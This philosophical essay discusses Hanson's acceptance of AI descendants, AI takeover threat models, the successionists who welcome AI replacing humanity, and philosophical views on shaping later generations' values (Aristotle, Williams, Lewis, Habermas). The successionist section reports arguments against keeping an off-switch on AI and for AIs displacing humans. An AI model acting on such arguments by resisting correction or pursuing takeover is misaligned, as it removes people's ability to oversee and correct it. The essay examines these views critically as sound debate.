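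A comment under Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson on this point. It argues that smart people could defeat everyone else if they banded together, but they don't, because they have different interests and no sense of being one group. AIs might be as divided, and an AI plotting a takeover would risk exposure each time it recruited another. This counts against stories in which all AIs act as one. It is less reassuring about slower displacement, since farmers took foragers' land without uniting against them, while competing with one another for it.

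Hanson accepts that AIs could displace humans lawfully. AIs may be more patient and productive than people, and their owners may struggle to see what they are doing, so AIs' share of wealth could grow until humans no longer run civilization. He notes that critics would object even if AIs earned their position fairly. He hopes that displaced humans might live off their investments, like the human retirees in *The Age of Em*, but most people own few of the assets that AIs would need, so laws that protect property may do little for them. In a sudden transition, he says, most of them might starve unless charity or insurance paid out, so he recommends insurance that pays if robots take most jobs.

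### The exchange of 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, divides their case into two arguments. The first is that we can infer little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how selection or training shaped it. It would have been very hard, for example, to predict that evolution would produce creatures who like ice cream and sex with contraception. So we cannot predict what AIs will want once they are powerful, and they would kill us to get most of the things they could want. The second is that joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare among possible ones, so training is unlikely to produce them. In an example much like Yudkowsky's heaps, the book remarks that most alien species probably would not choose to have a large prime number of stones in every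 home. It argues that most powerful AIs would take as little interest in a future of happy, free people.

Hanson says these arguments "prove way too much". If we divide all the creatures that selection or training will have changed into a small "us" and a large "them", the large group could be our own great-grandchildren. We cannot predict what they will want, and they will be stronger than we are, so the first argument implies that they will kill us and that we must prevent them from existing. The second argument implies that the small group will contain no joy worth saving, because it will have changed too.

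The best reply is that the danger depends on how a mind changes and what stays fixed. Each human generation begins with babies whose brains are much like their grandparents' were, and culture then shapes creatures who already feel hunger, fear and affection. Anthropologists have found enormous variety in what people care about, but no people who care only about pebbles. A commenter on a forum post by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, says that human biology creates at least very strong biases toward certain values and that AIs need not share them. If so, AI is a natural focus for anyone who worries about future agents with terrible values. Hanson complained in 2023 that people who expected human descendants to share more of our values could hardly explain why, but shared biology is an explanation that does not depend on prejudice.

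Hanson has heard the argument that humans are less pliable than AIs, and he sees much less difference there than others do. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat culture as minor compared with DNA. His better answer, in a passage quoted in the same discussion, is that genetic engineering and direct changes to brains will make humans more changeable too. That is a good reason to worry about those technologies. But it makes human drift comparable to AI only after people begin to redesign their brains, so it is no reason to be calm about AI before then.

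The pace of change also matters. Aaronson told Hanson that people can accept each generation changing by 1%, even if the total change is eventually vast, because they have more chance to influence the next generation. Hanson would call this a preference for slower change rather than an objection to AI. That description is accurate, but a parent who objects to where a child is heading has years to say so, and a sudden AI takeover would not give people that time.

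Hanson's other criticisms of the book are stronger than his charge that it proves too much. He doubts that joy is rare and that we can learn nothing from training about what an AI will later want. He also doubts that all our influence must come early, since people might spend a long time rewarding some behaviour in AIs and discouraging the rest. In the comments on a repost of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argues that a taste for ice cream was roughly predictable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things, and new stimuli that resemble those things will set them off. If training goes wrong in similar ways, engineers could anticipate some of the failures. Erich Grunewald replies that this does not explain peacocks' tails, let alone poetry, chess or monasticism.

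Another comment quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by choosing which ones reproduce, and developers and customers likewise favour AIs that cooperate. The comparison supports Hanson's hope that AIs will suit the roles people give them. But on Boudry's account an animal is domesticated only while people control its reproduction, so the comparison is reassuring only while people decide which AIs get built, and Hanson wants AIs to end up choosing for themselves what they become.

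### What losing control would mean

If Hanson is right that human values would drift as far as AI values, consistency would require us to treat the two alike. But we could do that by worrying either less about AI or more about our great-grandchildren. Carlsmith's case for exerting more control would then cover both AIs and future humans. He points out that Hanson strengthens this case by denying that reasoning drives most changes in values. If moral insight drove them, we might expect to approve of our descendants' values once we understood them, as some people think Aristotle would have come to approve of the end of slavery.

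Hanson objects to control mainly because of the progress it could prevent. He thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes in history if they had seen them coming, and that the public did roughly that with nuclear energy. He expects progress to stop if people vote down AI and then each later change. He told Grace that he would rather our descendants spread across a million galaxies with very different values than stay in the solar system and slowly decay. Yet he has also grown wary of cultural change, and on The Jim Rutt Show he asks how far we can trust the winners of fights over values when they explain why everyone should be happy with the result.

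Garfinkel points out that in a fairly strong sense humanity has never controlled its future, though people often describe the danger from AI as losing that control. Nobody decided that farming would spread or that states, slavery and stricter hierarchies would follow, and he argues that no generation really chooses the future while competition or random drift is strong. He suggests three clearer worries. The first is that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. The second is that future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. The third is that humanity might soon have a rare chance to take control, by coordinating closely and locking some things in, and miss it.

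Any one of these worries could come true without the others. People trapped in the simulated world of *The Matrix* may have no less say over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have much less control over their own lives. Hanson's ems would be contented, though their world might still be a missed chance. And all three worries could come true even if AIs did roughly what their users intended. Garfinkel compares a missed chance to the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, a failure that had much more to do with politics than with engineering. He adds that missing the chance is bad only if the generation that took control would have chosen something better than the default.

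Garfinkel's point about farming supports Hanson's second premise. When foragers settled down, technology and economic life changed, and to a significant degree values followed. The foragers had not first come to like slavery or hierarchy. One reader noted, as a partial exception, that rates of vegetarianism have differed greatly between India and southern China for centuries, despite similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can matter a great deal, but thinks technology matters more over very long periods.

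AI still deserves attention, because some futures that nobody chose can be much worse than others. Garfinkel thinks the AI transition could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the foragers'. One reply to him adds that even if humanity never had control, it could still lose the potential for it. If AIs will take control one way or another, the period before they do is the first and last opportunity to shape the long run.

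### People who welcome AI successors

Hanson asks people to accept AI descendants, while others hope that AI will replace us. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to take our place. Sigal Samuel attended and reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is only carrying it for now. If AIs could carry it further, and experience bliss that we cannot imagine, he thinks we should let them.

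Faggella's reason is that AI lives could be better than ours. Others appeal to intelligence and fitness. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, has faith in a drive in the universe toward more intelligent systems and says he has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, said in July 2023 that "we should not resist succession". In an October 2026 post reproduced in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

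In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) distinguishes utilitarians, who would accept replacement by AIs for greater wellbeing, from accelerationists, who would accept it because AIs will be fitter. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs will be morally superior, and about 5% because AIs will be better at surviving. Hendrycks says the accelerationist view amounts to "might makes right". This is a fair objection to anyone who treats winning as proof of merit, and Bostrom's example of a plague that outlives the mammals is a good counterexample to that idea.

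Part of the objection applies to Hanson too. He told Mowshowitz that creatures loyal to their lineage will win out over creatures loyal to their present form, and suggested we might therefore embrace our partiality toward biological minds less. But he doesn't say AIs would deserve to replace us or that their lives would be better. He expects AIs and humans to live under the same law for a long time, and would like humans to keep their property.

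Hanson predicts that our AI descendants will still argue passionately about Plato and Aristotle. His reasoning favours a civilization of such AIs, even if they are no happier than we are, over one that is happier than any human society could be but has inherited nothing from us. Faggella's reasoning favours the happier civilization. The successionist closest to Hanson in Samuel's article is a researcher at a major AI company, who told her over drinks that he would be fine with humans not surviving because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit. Sutton also compares AIs to children, asking in an article quoted by Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

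Many people who expect humans to give way do not want AIs of this kind to replace them. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, notes that much of Silicon Valley objects to being displaced by new machines and hopes instead for posthumans who would be transformed versions of us, such as uploaded minds. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a more common view she calls "handoverism", in which humanity survives but lets a benevolent AI direct its future. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander, who was ready to defend his provincial values against the em world, writes that he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly distinct individuals.

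Hanson explains the fear of AI as an old instinct about strangers. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, similarly explains why some people welcome AI successors. People who build a technology they consider dangerous feel conflicted, and they are drawn to stories in which their work makes them heroes and the future turns out well. Both explanations may be accurate, but neither shows whether AI systems would be good descendants.

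Samuel's own answer to the successionists is that things are valuable only to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, and that we are valuable to ourselves. The essay *why i am not a successionist* likewise favors a future in which our actual descendants spread among the planets over one with a supposedly better AI, even if the human future is slower to arrive and has less total welfare. Hendrycks builds a similar partiality into a theory he calls Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. He thinks it rules out replacing humanity. Hanson could accept the weighting and still disagree, because he thinks AIs that inherit our jokes, laws and quarrels are closely connected to us already.

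## Aristotle, slavery and the judgment of later generations

Hanson also defends the freedom of descendants by pointing to our own ancestors. In the conversations Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says that anyone who has descendants risks their forgetting what now seems important, and that our ancestors took this risk with us. The usual example is the ancient Greeks, who kept slaves. If they had found a way to make their values permanent, we might still keep slaves today. We are glad they didn't, so it seems we should leave our own descendants free too.

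Carlsmith thinks our gladness is a poor test, because almost any being is glad that nobody gave it different values. Suppose we accidentally caused a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. They would be glad we hadn't steered their values, since steering would have led to less suffering, but their gladness wouldn't show that we had been right to leave things alone.

The same would hold if an Athenian lawgiver had fixed his city's values for good and his heirs still owned slaves today. The masters among them would be grateful to him, and a description of our world would disgust them. Some people would be glad whichever way history went, so we can't tell from their gladness which way was better.

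Part of our gladness comes from owing our existence to how history went, rather than from our values. This is the non-identity problem again. We also owe our existence to ancient plagues and massacres, and that doesn't make them good.

We can still learn something from what later people say about their world. The slaves in that permanent Athens would complain, which would be good evidence that their lives were going badly. But a lawgiver who could also shape the slaves' values might leave them with no complaints. Future beings also can't tell us which future beings to create. Pebblesorters would vote for a world of Pebblesorters and music lovers for a world of music lovers, so the result would depend on which of them we chose to consult.

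It is also doubtful that the Greeks did us a favour that we could now do for our descendants. Hanson himself says that our ancestors didn't know how strange things would get and so didn't coordinate to prevent it. Toleration in Forst's sense is voluntary, so people who did not foresee how strange we would be did not tolerate us. Carlsmith adds that nobody knows how hard the Greeks tried to shape later values, or how far they succeeded.

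### Asking Aristotle instead

Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made our values more Greek. One traditional answer is that they would, because Aristotle would come to agree with us if we could sit down with him and explain why nobody is by nature another person's property. On this view, if he had somehow prevented abolition, he would have been making a mistake by his own lights.

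This creates a dilemma for Hanson, who thinks reasoning has had little to do with how values change. If reasoning did lead people to reject slavery, Aristotle might follow it and welcome the result. But then the example only supports accepting changes that come from reasoning, and Hanson is asking us to accept changes that don't. If reasoning had little to do with the rejection of slavery, Aristotle might understand everything about our world and still be horrified. In that case he had no reason to welcome us, and by analogy we have no reason to welcome descendants who would horrify us.

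Hanson can take a position between these, because what causes a change is separate from whether Aristotle could accept it. Slavery might have ended for economic reasons, and Aristotle might still have given it up after hearing the arguments. If unreasoned change often led to the values people would have reached by reflection, that would be a real argument for leaving values alone. Showing this would take many cases, though, and people pick abolition because it is the case that turned out best.

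When Mowshowitz said that people from the past would, on reflection, endorse the end of slavery, Hanson listed changes he thought they would reject: we no longer worship their gods or honour their family lines, and we talk back to authority, indulge ourselves, care more about romance than family duty, and dominate nature. Mowshowitz thought many of the old attitudes had been practical, so someone who worshipped Apollo for the benefits would stop on learning there weren't any. Hanson answered that most people don't see their attitudes to marriage, war and death as serving a purpose. He may be right, but the more changes the Greeks would have rejected, the more reason they had to stop us if they could.

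It is also hard to say what would count as Aristotle coming to accept modern values. Aaronson mentioned a novel by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato visits the modern world and adopts its values at once. Aaronson found that implausible, but thought the modern world might seem ordinary to Plato after a decade. Yet a modern visitor might get used to slavery after ten years in ancient Athens. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines Martians who threaten to destroy the planet unless people agree on one form of ethical life. After a couple of generations people might well agree, but only because of the threat. Williams allows that the Martians would have given people a satisfactory way of life if it still satisfied them when they could reflect freely, without the threat or a myth to support it. By that standard, Plato's approval would matter only if he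 still approved when he remembered Athens and was free to argue.

### What the Greeks thought about slavery

In *Politics*, Aristotle argues with some of his contemporaries who, he reports, thought that only law distinguished slave from free and that slavery was unjust because it interfered with nature. One Greek critic whose words survive, Alcidamas, a contemporary of the orator Isocrates, is supposed to have said that "nature never made anyone a slave."

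Aristotle defends slavery in two steps. He first argues that households need slaves as living tools, and says that if a shuttle could weave by itself, masters would not need slaves. This would explain why there have to be slaves, but not why any particular person should be one. So he adds that some people can follow reasoning but have no reason of their own, and are better off with a master. Awkwardly for his argument, he concedes that nature means to give slaves and free men different bodies but often fails, and that the law of war can enslave people who aren't slaves by nature.

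Williams (1993) argues in *Shame and Necessity* that this defence was unusual. Most Greeks thought slavery was necessary for the life they valued, and that becoming a slave was a disaster that could happen to anyone. Williams infers that they did not consider slavery just. People who think a punishment is just believe the criminal has no real reason to complain, whereas the Greeks thought any rational captive would complain. But they did not call slavery unjust either, since that would have implied that it ought to end, and few could imagine how it might.

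The line between slave and free was easy to see as arbitrary. Accounts survive for 86 men who worked on the Erechtheum, a temple in Athens: 24 citizens, 42 resident foreigners and 20 slaves. Those on a daily wage all earned the same. Yet Athenian courts accepted a slave's evidence only if the slave had given it under torture.

Aristotle wanted to show that slavery, properly run, would force nobody to live against their nature. Williams thinks the attempt fails because it requires slaves to be something like domestic animals, yet able to understand instructions and to have better or worse characters.

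Williams concludes that we can reject slavery using ideas the Greeks already had. They knew that it rested on force and that luck decided who suffered it, and it is hard to call such an arrangement just once someone raises the question. If he is right, most Greeks could have accepted abolition without new values, but they needed to see a society that managed without slaves. Economic change, such as the arrival of self-moving looms, could have helped by removing an obstacle to an argument they could already follow.

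Aristotle would be harder to persuade, but much of his case depends on factual claims. A lecture on Williams, *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), explains his view of reasons with the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. On this view, he has no reason to drink it. Aristotle's belief that some people cannot reason for themselves is a mistake of this kind. If he met former slaves running businesses and teaching philosophy, he would have to give up that belief or find another defence.

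So Aristotle might well have come to agree with us about slavery, which makes slavery a poor model for the changes Hanson expects. Even within Greek life, it was a relatively easy case. According to Williams, most Greeks regarded the role of women as natural and did not usually consider it bad luck to be a woman, and Aristotle gives women's subordination only a phrase at the crucial point in *Politics*. The idea that women could rule was available, since Plato argued that nobody should be barred from ruling just for being a woman, but labor-saving technology such as better looms would not have been enough to persuade Aristotle.

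For some changes in values, there may be no fact about what Aristotle would conclude. Fricker (2020), in *Bernard Williams as a Philosopher of Ethical Freedom*, interprets all of Williams's ethics as stemming from the conviction that universal rationality leaves it largely open how a person should live. Even if we corrected every false belief Aristotle held about old age, he might still either accept or reject the view that the young should defer to their elders.

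The history does support a narrower argument for leaving descendants some freedom. Williams thinks we regard some of our own institutions much as the Greeks regarded slavery. We can see that they treat people brutally and arbitrarily, but we hesitate to call them unjust, partly because the supposed alternatives have failed. Our descendants may find alternatives that work. Our own values would give us reason to welcome that, as many Greeks would have had reason to welcome a world without slaves. That reason would not extend to descendants who had stopped caring whether anyone was free.

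### What Hanson could say

Hanson could drop the appeal to gladness and use his evolutionary argument in Quillette instead, saying that Aristotle should have welcomed us because we are his descendants. But Aristotle would then have had just as much reason to welcome the suffering-maximizers if they had been his descendants.

He could also say that control was never possible. He told Grace that reducing the risk of descendants forgetting what we care about did not seem feasible. Aristotle could not have fixed the values of the twenty-first century, but his influence lasted a very long time, and not always for the better. Williams notes that defenders of slavery took up Aristotle's idea of natural slaves some two thousand years later, though they relied more on Scripture. People today may have at least as much influence as Aristotle had, and they can't avoid deciding how to use it.

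A third answer is that change has a good record. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson says that if long-term change has been good on net, that is partly because people didn't see it coming and so couldn't stop it. But it is hard to decide who should judge the record. Lantz imagines a time machine that can take you to a random moment in history or to a hundred years after it, and he suspects most people would choose the later date. A later date in the past is usually closer to our own values, so this preference partly reflects the same gladness, and an Athenian given the same choice might prefer the earlier date.

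Mowshowitz expects people from the past to approve of our longer lives, better health and comfortable houses. Hanson could say that these gains require strange values, and that Aristotle should have accepted both. This argument is more promising than any based on gladness, because Aristotle already wanted these things. It also makes whether he should have accepted depend on how strange the values are. Longer lives would be no compensation if people spent them torturing one another, and might be poor compensation if people spent them sorting pebbles.

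### Whether distance prevents judgment

The Greeks shared enough with us that we can imagine arguing with them. Nobody today could come to live for pebble heaps, and we might wonder whether we can judge people who do. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams distinguishes real confrontations between outlooks from notional ones. A confrontation is real when both outlooks are real options for some group, and notional when people know about both but at least one is not a real option for them. An outlook is a real option for people if they already hold it, or if they could live by it in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their grip on reality. The life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone now, even if enthusiasts try to recreate it.

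Williams's "relativism of distance" is the view that words such as "good" and "wrong" apply to an outlook only in real confrontations. He doesn't extend it to foreign cultures today, because all cultures are now in contact. He also thinks justice may be an exception, since older ideas of justice survive in ours. So we may be able to call Athenian slavery unjust without judging the samurai's outlook as a whole.

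People can usually judge a view even if they could not adopt it. Williams's example is phlogiston theory, an abandoned account of combustion. Chemists could not go back to working within it, but they can still say that it is false. Williams treats ethics differently because he sees no hope that the truth of ethical conclusions will lead thinkers to converge on them. Even so, he denies that this obliges anyone to regard all outlooks equally kindly. He calls that inference confused because it turns relativism into a universal duty of toleration, which is not a relativist idea.

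Williams then applies the view to the future, which he considers a unique case. Our confrontation with a future society's values can be purely notional, yet we can have some responsibility for them. He thinks we would need to believe our values were objective to try to ensure that later generations shared them, and he considers that belief misguided. He concludes that we should not try to "seal determinate values into future society," but should leave people enough resources for a decent life, what we take to be our knowledge, and the practice of free inquiry. He allows that we may try to pass on more than this to our children. He also admits that free inquiry is not neutral, because it suits some ways of life and rules out others.

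His advice is attractive, but distance alone cannot justify it. The suffering-maximizers' outlook is no more a real option for us than the samurai's, and it would be very strange if we therefore couldn't call their future bad. Williams himself says that what matters above all is whether people have to settle which life one group or another is going to live. Anyone who can affect which beings come to exist has to settle this, even if they won't live those lives themselves. Distance also builds up gradually. Most generations could live by much of what their children believe, so people can judge each change even if the eventual result is too distant to imagine.

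Protecting a value also does not require believing that it is objective. Alexander was ready to defend his values against the em world while admitting that they might be arbitrary, and Williams does not show that this is incoherent. Distance does give us a reason to distrust our descriptions of remote people. Williams complains that many stories about the distant past are closer to fairy tales than to accounts of real societies, and stories about the distant future are likely to be worse.

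### If there are moral truths, and if there are not

For a moral realist, slavery in Athens was wrong whether or not any Athenian could have come to see it. How much Aristotle's imagined verdict matters then depends on how reliably reflection finds moral truth. If it is very reliable, an Aristotle who understood everything and was still horrified would be evidence that we have gone wrong. Carlsmith points out that, likewise, if reflection would reveal the moral truth to us, a future that would horrify us on full reflection really is horrifying. A realist who thinks reflection often fails can say that Aristotle might have been permanently mistaken, but has to admit that we might be too. On either view, our descendants' approval of their own values carries weight only if it comes from discovering moral truth.

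For an anti-realist, neither Aristotle's horror at our values nor our gladness that they replaced his would show that either set of values is mistaken. He could have had good reason, by his values, to prevent ours from taking hold, while we have good reason, by ours, to be glad he didn't. These reasons are compatible, in the same way that two chess players can each have a reason to win. But this also means that our descendants' approval gives us no reason for restraint, just as our approval gave Aristotle no reason for it. An anti-realist who wants to leave our descendants free needs a reason based on something she already values, such as people's freedom to run their own lives. That value gives her no reason to allow a future in which some of them own the others.

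## C. S. Lewis's planners who choose their descendants' values

Williams advised people not to seal their values into future society. Some forty years earlier, in *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis (1944) had imagined people with the power to do so. Lewis was a literary scholar and a Christian, though he says the book is not an argument for God. It argues that anyone who chooses the values of later generations without answering to an objective standard is a tyrant, however kind their intentions. If Lewis is right, an anti-realist has no decent way to influence her descendants' values.

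### How power over nature becomes power over descendants

Lewis starts by asking who holds the power in "man's conquest of nature", using the aeroplane, the radio and contraception as examples. An air passenger can't fly by himself and has to pay someone who is free to turn him away. Others could also use aircraft to bomb him and radio to feed him propaganda. Contraception lets the living decide whether later people will exist and, if used for selective breeding, what they will be like. Lewis concludes that humanity's power over nature is really power that some people hold over others, with nature as the tool.

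Carlsmith points out in *On the abolition of man* that this is too hasty. Selling someone a plane ticket usually gives him an option he lacked, and the total amount of power can grow, so one person's gain need not be another's loss. But Carlsmith accepts that new tools often create new ways to dominate people.

Lewis then argues that each generation shapes the next and also rejects part of what it inherited. He supposes that one age learns to make its descendants whatever it likes through breeding and a perfected psychology. That age will have escaped its ancestors' influence, and its descendants will be unable to escape its own. They may own wonderful machines, but the earlier age will already have decided how they use them. Even within that age, only a minority will hold the power, so a few hundred people, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, will rule billions upon billions.

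### Old birds and poultry-keepers

Lewis does not object to shaping the young, which people have always tried to do. He thinks the Conditioners would differ from earlier teachers in two ways. First, they would succeed. Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no inclination towards poetry, and Lewis is grateful that real mothers, nurses and children stubbornly resisted such schemes. Second, and more important in his view, earlier teachers answered to a standard they had not made.

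Lewis calls this standard the Tao, a word he borrows from Chinese thought for the doctrine that some attitudes are true to the way things are and others are false to it. A Roman father who believes that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country, and tells his son so, is passing on a belief he himself lives by. Another man might think the saying is nonsense but teach it anyway, because he will be safer if other people's sons believe it. Lewis compares the first man to a grown bird teaching young birds to fly, and the second to a poultry-keeper, who makes the birds "thus or thus for purposes of which the birds know nothing."

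Lewis accepts that traditional morality can develop. He compares a good moral reformer to a great poet, who changes a language out of love for it, and a bad one to a theorist who wants to respell it for commercial convenience. He adds that people who reject traditional morality for the sake of posterity took their concern for posterity from that morality. It also tells them to honour their ancestors, and he sees no principle for keeping one duty and dropping the other.

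The Conditioners have no such standard, because they regard conscience as one more natural process under their control. They have to decide whether later people will have a sense of duty. Lewis argues that they cannot rely on their own sense of duty to decide this, because they would be assuming that it has worth, which is the question they have to settle. The same goes for kindness and for the wish to preserve the species. They can only follow whatever they happen to want, which depends on heredity, digestion and the weather. So once the Conditioners have full control over human nature, their natural impulses determine what everyone becomes. Lewis does not suppose that they are wicked, since they have abandoned the morality by which anyone could judge them wicked. He concludes that rulers can avoid being tyrants only if they believe in values that bind them as well as the people they rule.

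### Fear of a conclusion, and ordinary parents

Carlsmith takes this seriously because he thinks advanced AI could put some people, perhaps people alive now, in roughly the Conditioners' position, and because many of those working on the problem are anti-realists. He accepts much of Lewis's argument if moral realism is true. In that case, people who had stopped believing in moral truth might use their power badly. Even if they used it well, they would be imposing their preferences on their descendants instead of responding to a moral truth that bound them both.

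But Lewis says very little about what people should do if there is no objective standard, and Carlsmith complains that Lewis relies on making that possibility frightening. A frightening conclusion can still be true, and if this one is, believing in objective value anyway wouldn't help. If a ruler is a tyrant, his mistaken belief in his own authority doesn't free his subjects, and it makes him less likely to notice what he is doing.

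This is slightly unfair to Lewis, who admits in his second lecture that a doctrine might be true even if accepting it would destroy society. His separate argument for the Tao is that nobody can derive a value from facts or instincts alone, so anyone who values anything must start from a value they cannot prove. An anti-realist can accept this, because a value can serve as a starting point without being objective.

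Carlsmith's second reply is that Lewis's argument also condemns ordinary parents. If there is no objective standard, the sincere Roman father doesn't have one either. He shapes his son according to his own values, just as the Conditioners do, only less effectively. He cannot avoid this by helping the boy discover what he already values, because a small child has few settled values to discover. Suppose a mother teaches her daughter to share, then wonders whether the girl was always going to be someone who despised sharing. There may be no answer, because what the girl becomes depends partly on what her mother teaches her. Carlsmith describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. He thinks adults are partly clay too, so the friends, artists and lovers who shape them would also be tyrants on Lewis's view.

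Lewis's contrast between old birds and poultry-keepers still works, but it doesn't depend on objective value. A father might think that the value of courage rests only on human attitudes and still love it, hold himself to it and want his son to have it for the boy's own sake. He would be like the old bird teaching its young to fly. An inquisitor might be certain that his faith is objectively true and break people until they share it. Carlsmith similarly argues that even if a set of values were true, that would not make it acceptable to force them into people's heads.

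Lewis could answer that the father's standard binds him only as long as he cares about it, and that a Conditioner could edit his concern away. Carlsmith thinks that being able to change what you love doesn't stop you from loving it now. Someone who could make herself love cruelty instead of joy can decline because she loves joy and doesn't want a cruel world. Lewis would say that she is using her love of joy to judge whether to keep it. She is, but she isn't confused about that, and any judgment she made would draw on something she cares about. This shows that Conditioners could have reasons for what they do, but it is less reassuring for their descendants, because a Conditioner who loved obedience could reason in the same way.

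### Alice, Bob and the boulder

Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis misunderstands what it is to choose a future person's values. He returns to his example of a boulder that can create either of two people. This time it is rolling toward a button that will create Alice, who wants only to maximize the number of paperclips. You divert it to a button that creates Bob instead, who loves joy and beauty and is very glad to be alive.

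Lewis's argument implies that you have made Bob a slave by creating him instead of Alice. But Alice never exists, so you have not overridden what she wanted, as you would have if you had broken into her house while she slept and rewired her brain to make her love joy. And Bob wants the life you gave him. Lewis complains that planners make later generations what they are without giving them any say, but nobody has ever had a say in their own conception.

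Most choices about the distant future are more like diverting the boulder than breaking into the house. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a country choosing whether to conserve its resources or use them up. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After a couple of centuries, everyone alive might be a person who would never have existed under the other policy. If the country has used up its resources, these people will be poorer than the conservers' descendants would have been. But their lives are still worth living, and conservation would not have made them better off, because they would never have been born.

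This creates the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. By that test, using up the resources did no wrong to the people who came later. Most people think it was wrong anyway, so they have to either give up the intuition or find someone the policy harmed.

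The problem gives people who want to influence their descendants' values a defence, but that defence also covers choices they might reject. Bob cannot say that you robbed him of a better life, but Alice could not have said so either if you had pushed the boulder towards her button. Someone who created a world of contented Pebblesorters would have the same defence. If an act could be wrong only by being bad for someone, nobody could object to any of these choices on behalf of the people created. Anyone who thinks creating Alice would be worse therefore has to say what is worse about a future of paperclips. Carlsmith also warns that it is hard to build an ethics on the difference between creating people and altering them. A simple utilitarian sees no difference between creating Bob and rewiring Alice if both produce the same happiness.

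Lewis could say instead that Bob is not free, because you settled in advance what he would choose. Carlsmith extends the example to answer this. Whoever comes into existence will receive a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. You want it to make joy, and you are very good at predicting people, so you create Bob, expecting him to choose joy. He thinks about it for as long as he likes and makes joy, because he loves it more than paperclips. Nobody would have stopped him from making paperclips, and no device in his brain shocks him when he considers it.

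Carlsmith relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it. He supports it by asking you to imagine learning that some powerful being created you because you would end up pursuing your present goals. You could still quit your job or join the circus, just as you could before, because your brain and circumstances are the same. Some will reply that no choice with a complete causal explanation is free. In that case nobody is free, including people whom no one planned, so the Conditioners aren't to blame for their descendants' lack of freedom.

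If compatibilism is right, Lewis was wrong to think that planners take away freedom their descendants would otherwise have had. But freedom depends on more than how someone makes decisions. A slave with a kind master might live and think just as the free woman next door does, yet her master could sell her tomorrow. Carlsmith can accept this, since he counts a person's circumstances as well as her brain. So Bob's freedom depends partly on what you do after creating him. He is free if you give him the machine and leave, but less free if you keep a switch that would stop him if he ever reached for the paperclips, even if you never touch it.

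### Habermas on the designer and the designed

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raises an objection that applies even to someone who creates a person and then leaves them alone. He considers parents who choose some of their child's genes to suit their own preferences, perhaps to give her a talent for mathematics. He is concerned about how finding out would affect her view of herself, and he does not assume that genes determine her life.

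A person designed by others may feel that she shares the authorship of her life with them. She may also be unable to see herself as her designers' equal, because she can never change places with them. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents. Parents beget children and never the reverse, but Habermas says that this concerns only the child's existence, not what she is like. He thinks that people can treat one another as equals only if nobody's dependence on another person is irreversible.

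Habermas thinks upbringing differs from genetic design because a child can reject the expectations her parents convey through words and actions, even if it takes her until middle age. She cannot reject her genes in this way. Habermas considers parents who drill a small child until she becomes a tennis champion, which might be just as irreversible. He concludes that such drilling is open to the same criticism, not that genetic design is acceptable. He does accept genetic intervention to prevent serious disease, because parents can reasonably presume that the child would consent.

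The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked Habermas why it should matter whether a person's genes came from a designer or from luck and her parents' choice of partners. He answered that a designed person can demand to know why someone gave her this talent and not another. Elizabeth Fenton objected that Habermas treats human nature as fixed. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* defends him on the grounds that he knows human nature can change and does not want to preserve it simply because it is what we have now.

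Pugh (2014) argues in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* that many liberal critics have dismissed Habermas too quickly, and offers several better replies. If a child needs an unplanned genome to see her life as her own, curing a disease before birth should threaten that too. Some traits, such as a good memory, are useful for almost any plan of life, so parents who choose them are not choosing a plan for her. Habermas says a good memory can be a curse, but parents cannot be certain that bedtime stories will do a child good either. People can also examine the values they were brought up with and decide which to keep. Pugh quotes Bostrom's point that our descendants will probably have better technology and could undo our designs. But a child who hated a chosen trait might have to live with it for years before anyone would let her reverse it, and Pugh does not claim to have refuted Habermas.

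Habermas and Pugh mostly discuss talents, but values raise a harder problem. A girl whose parents chose her talent for mathematics may hate the subject, but if they had chosen her love of it, she would probably never complain. Pugh's replies are less reassuring in that case. The girl could examine her values, but she would be using a mind that her parents helped shape, and she could reverse their choice but would not want to. Habermas's argument also gets weaker, because it relies on a possible conflict between what the child wants and what the designers intended, and that conflict becomes less likely the more completely they choose her values.

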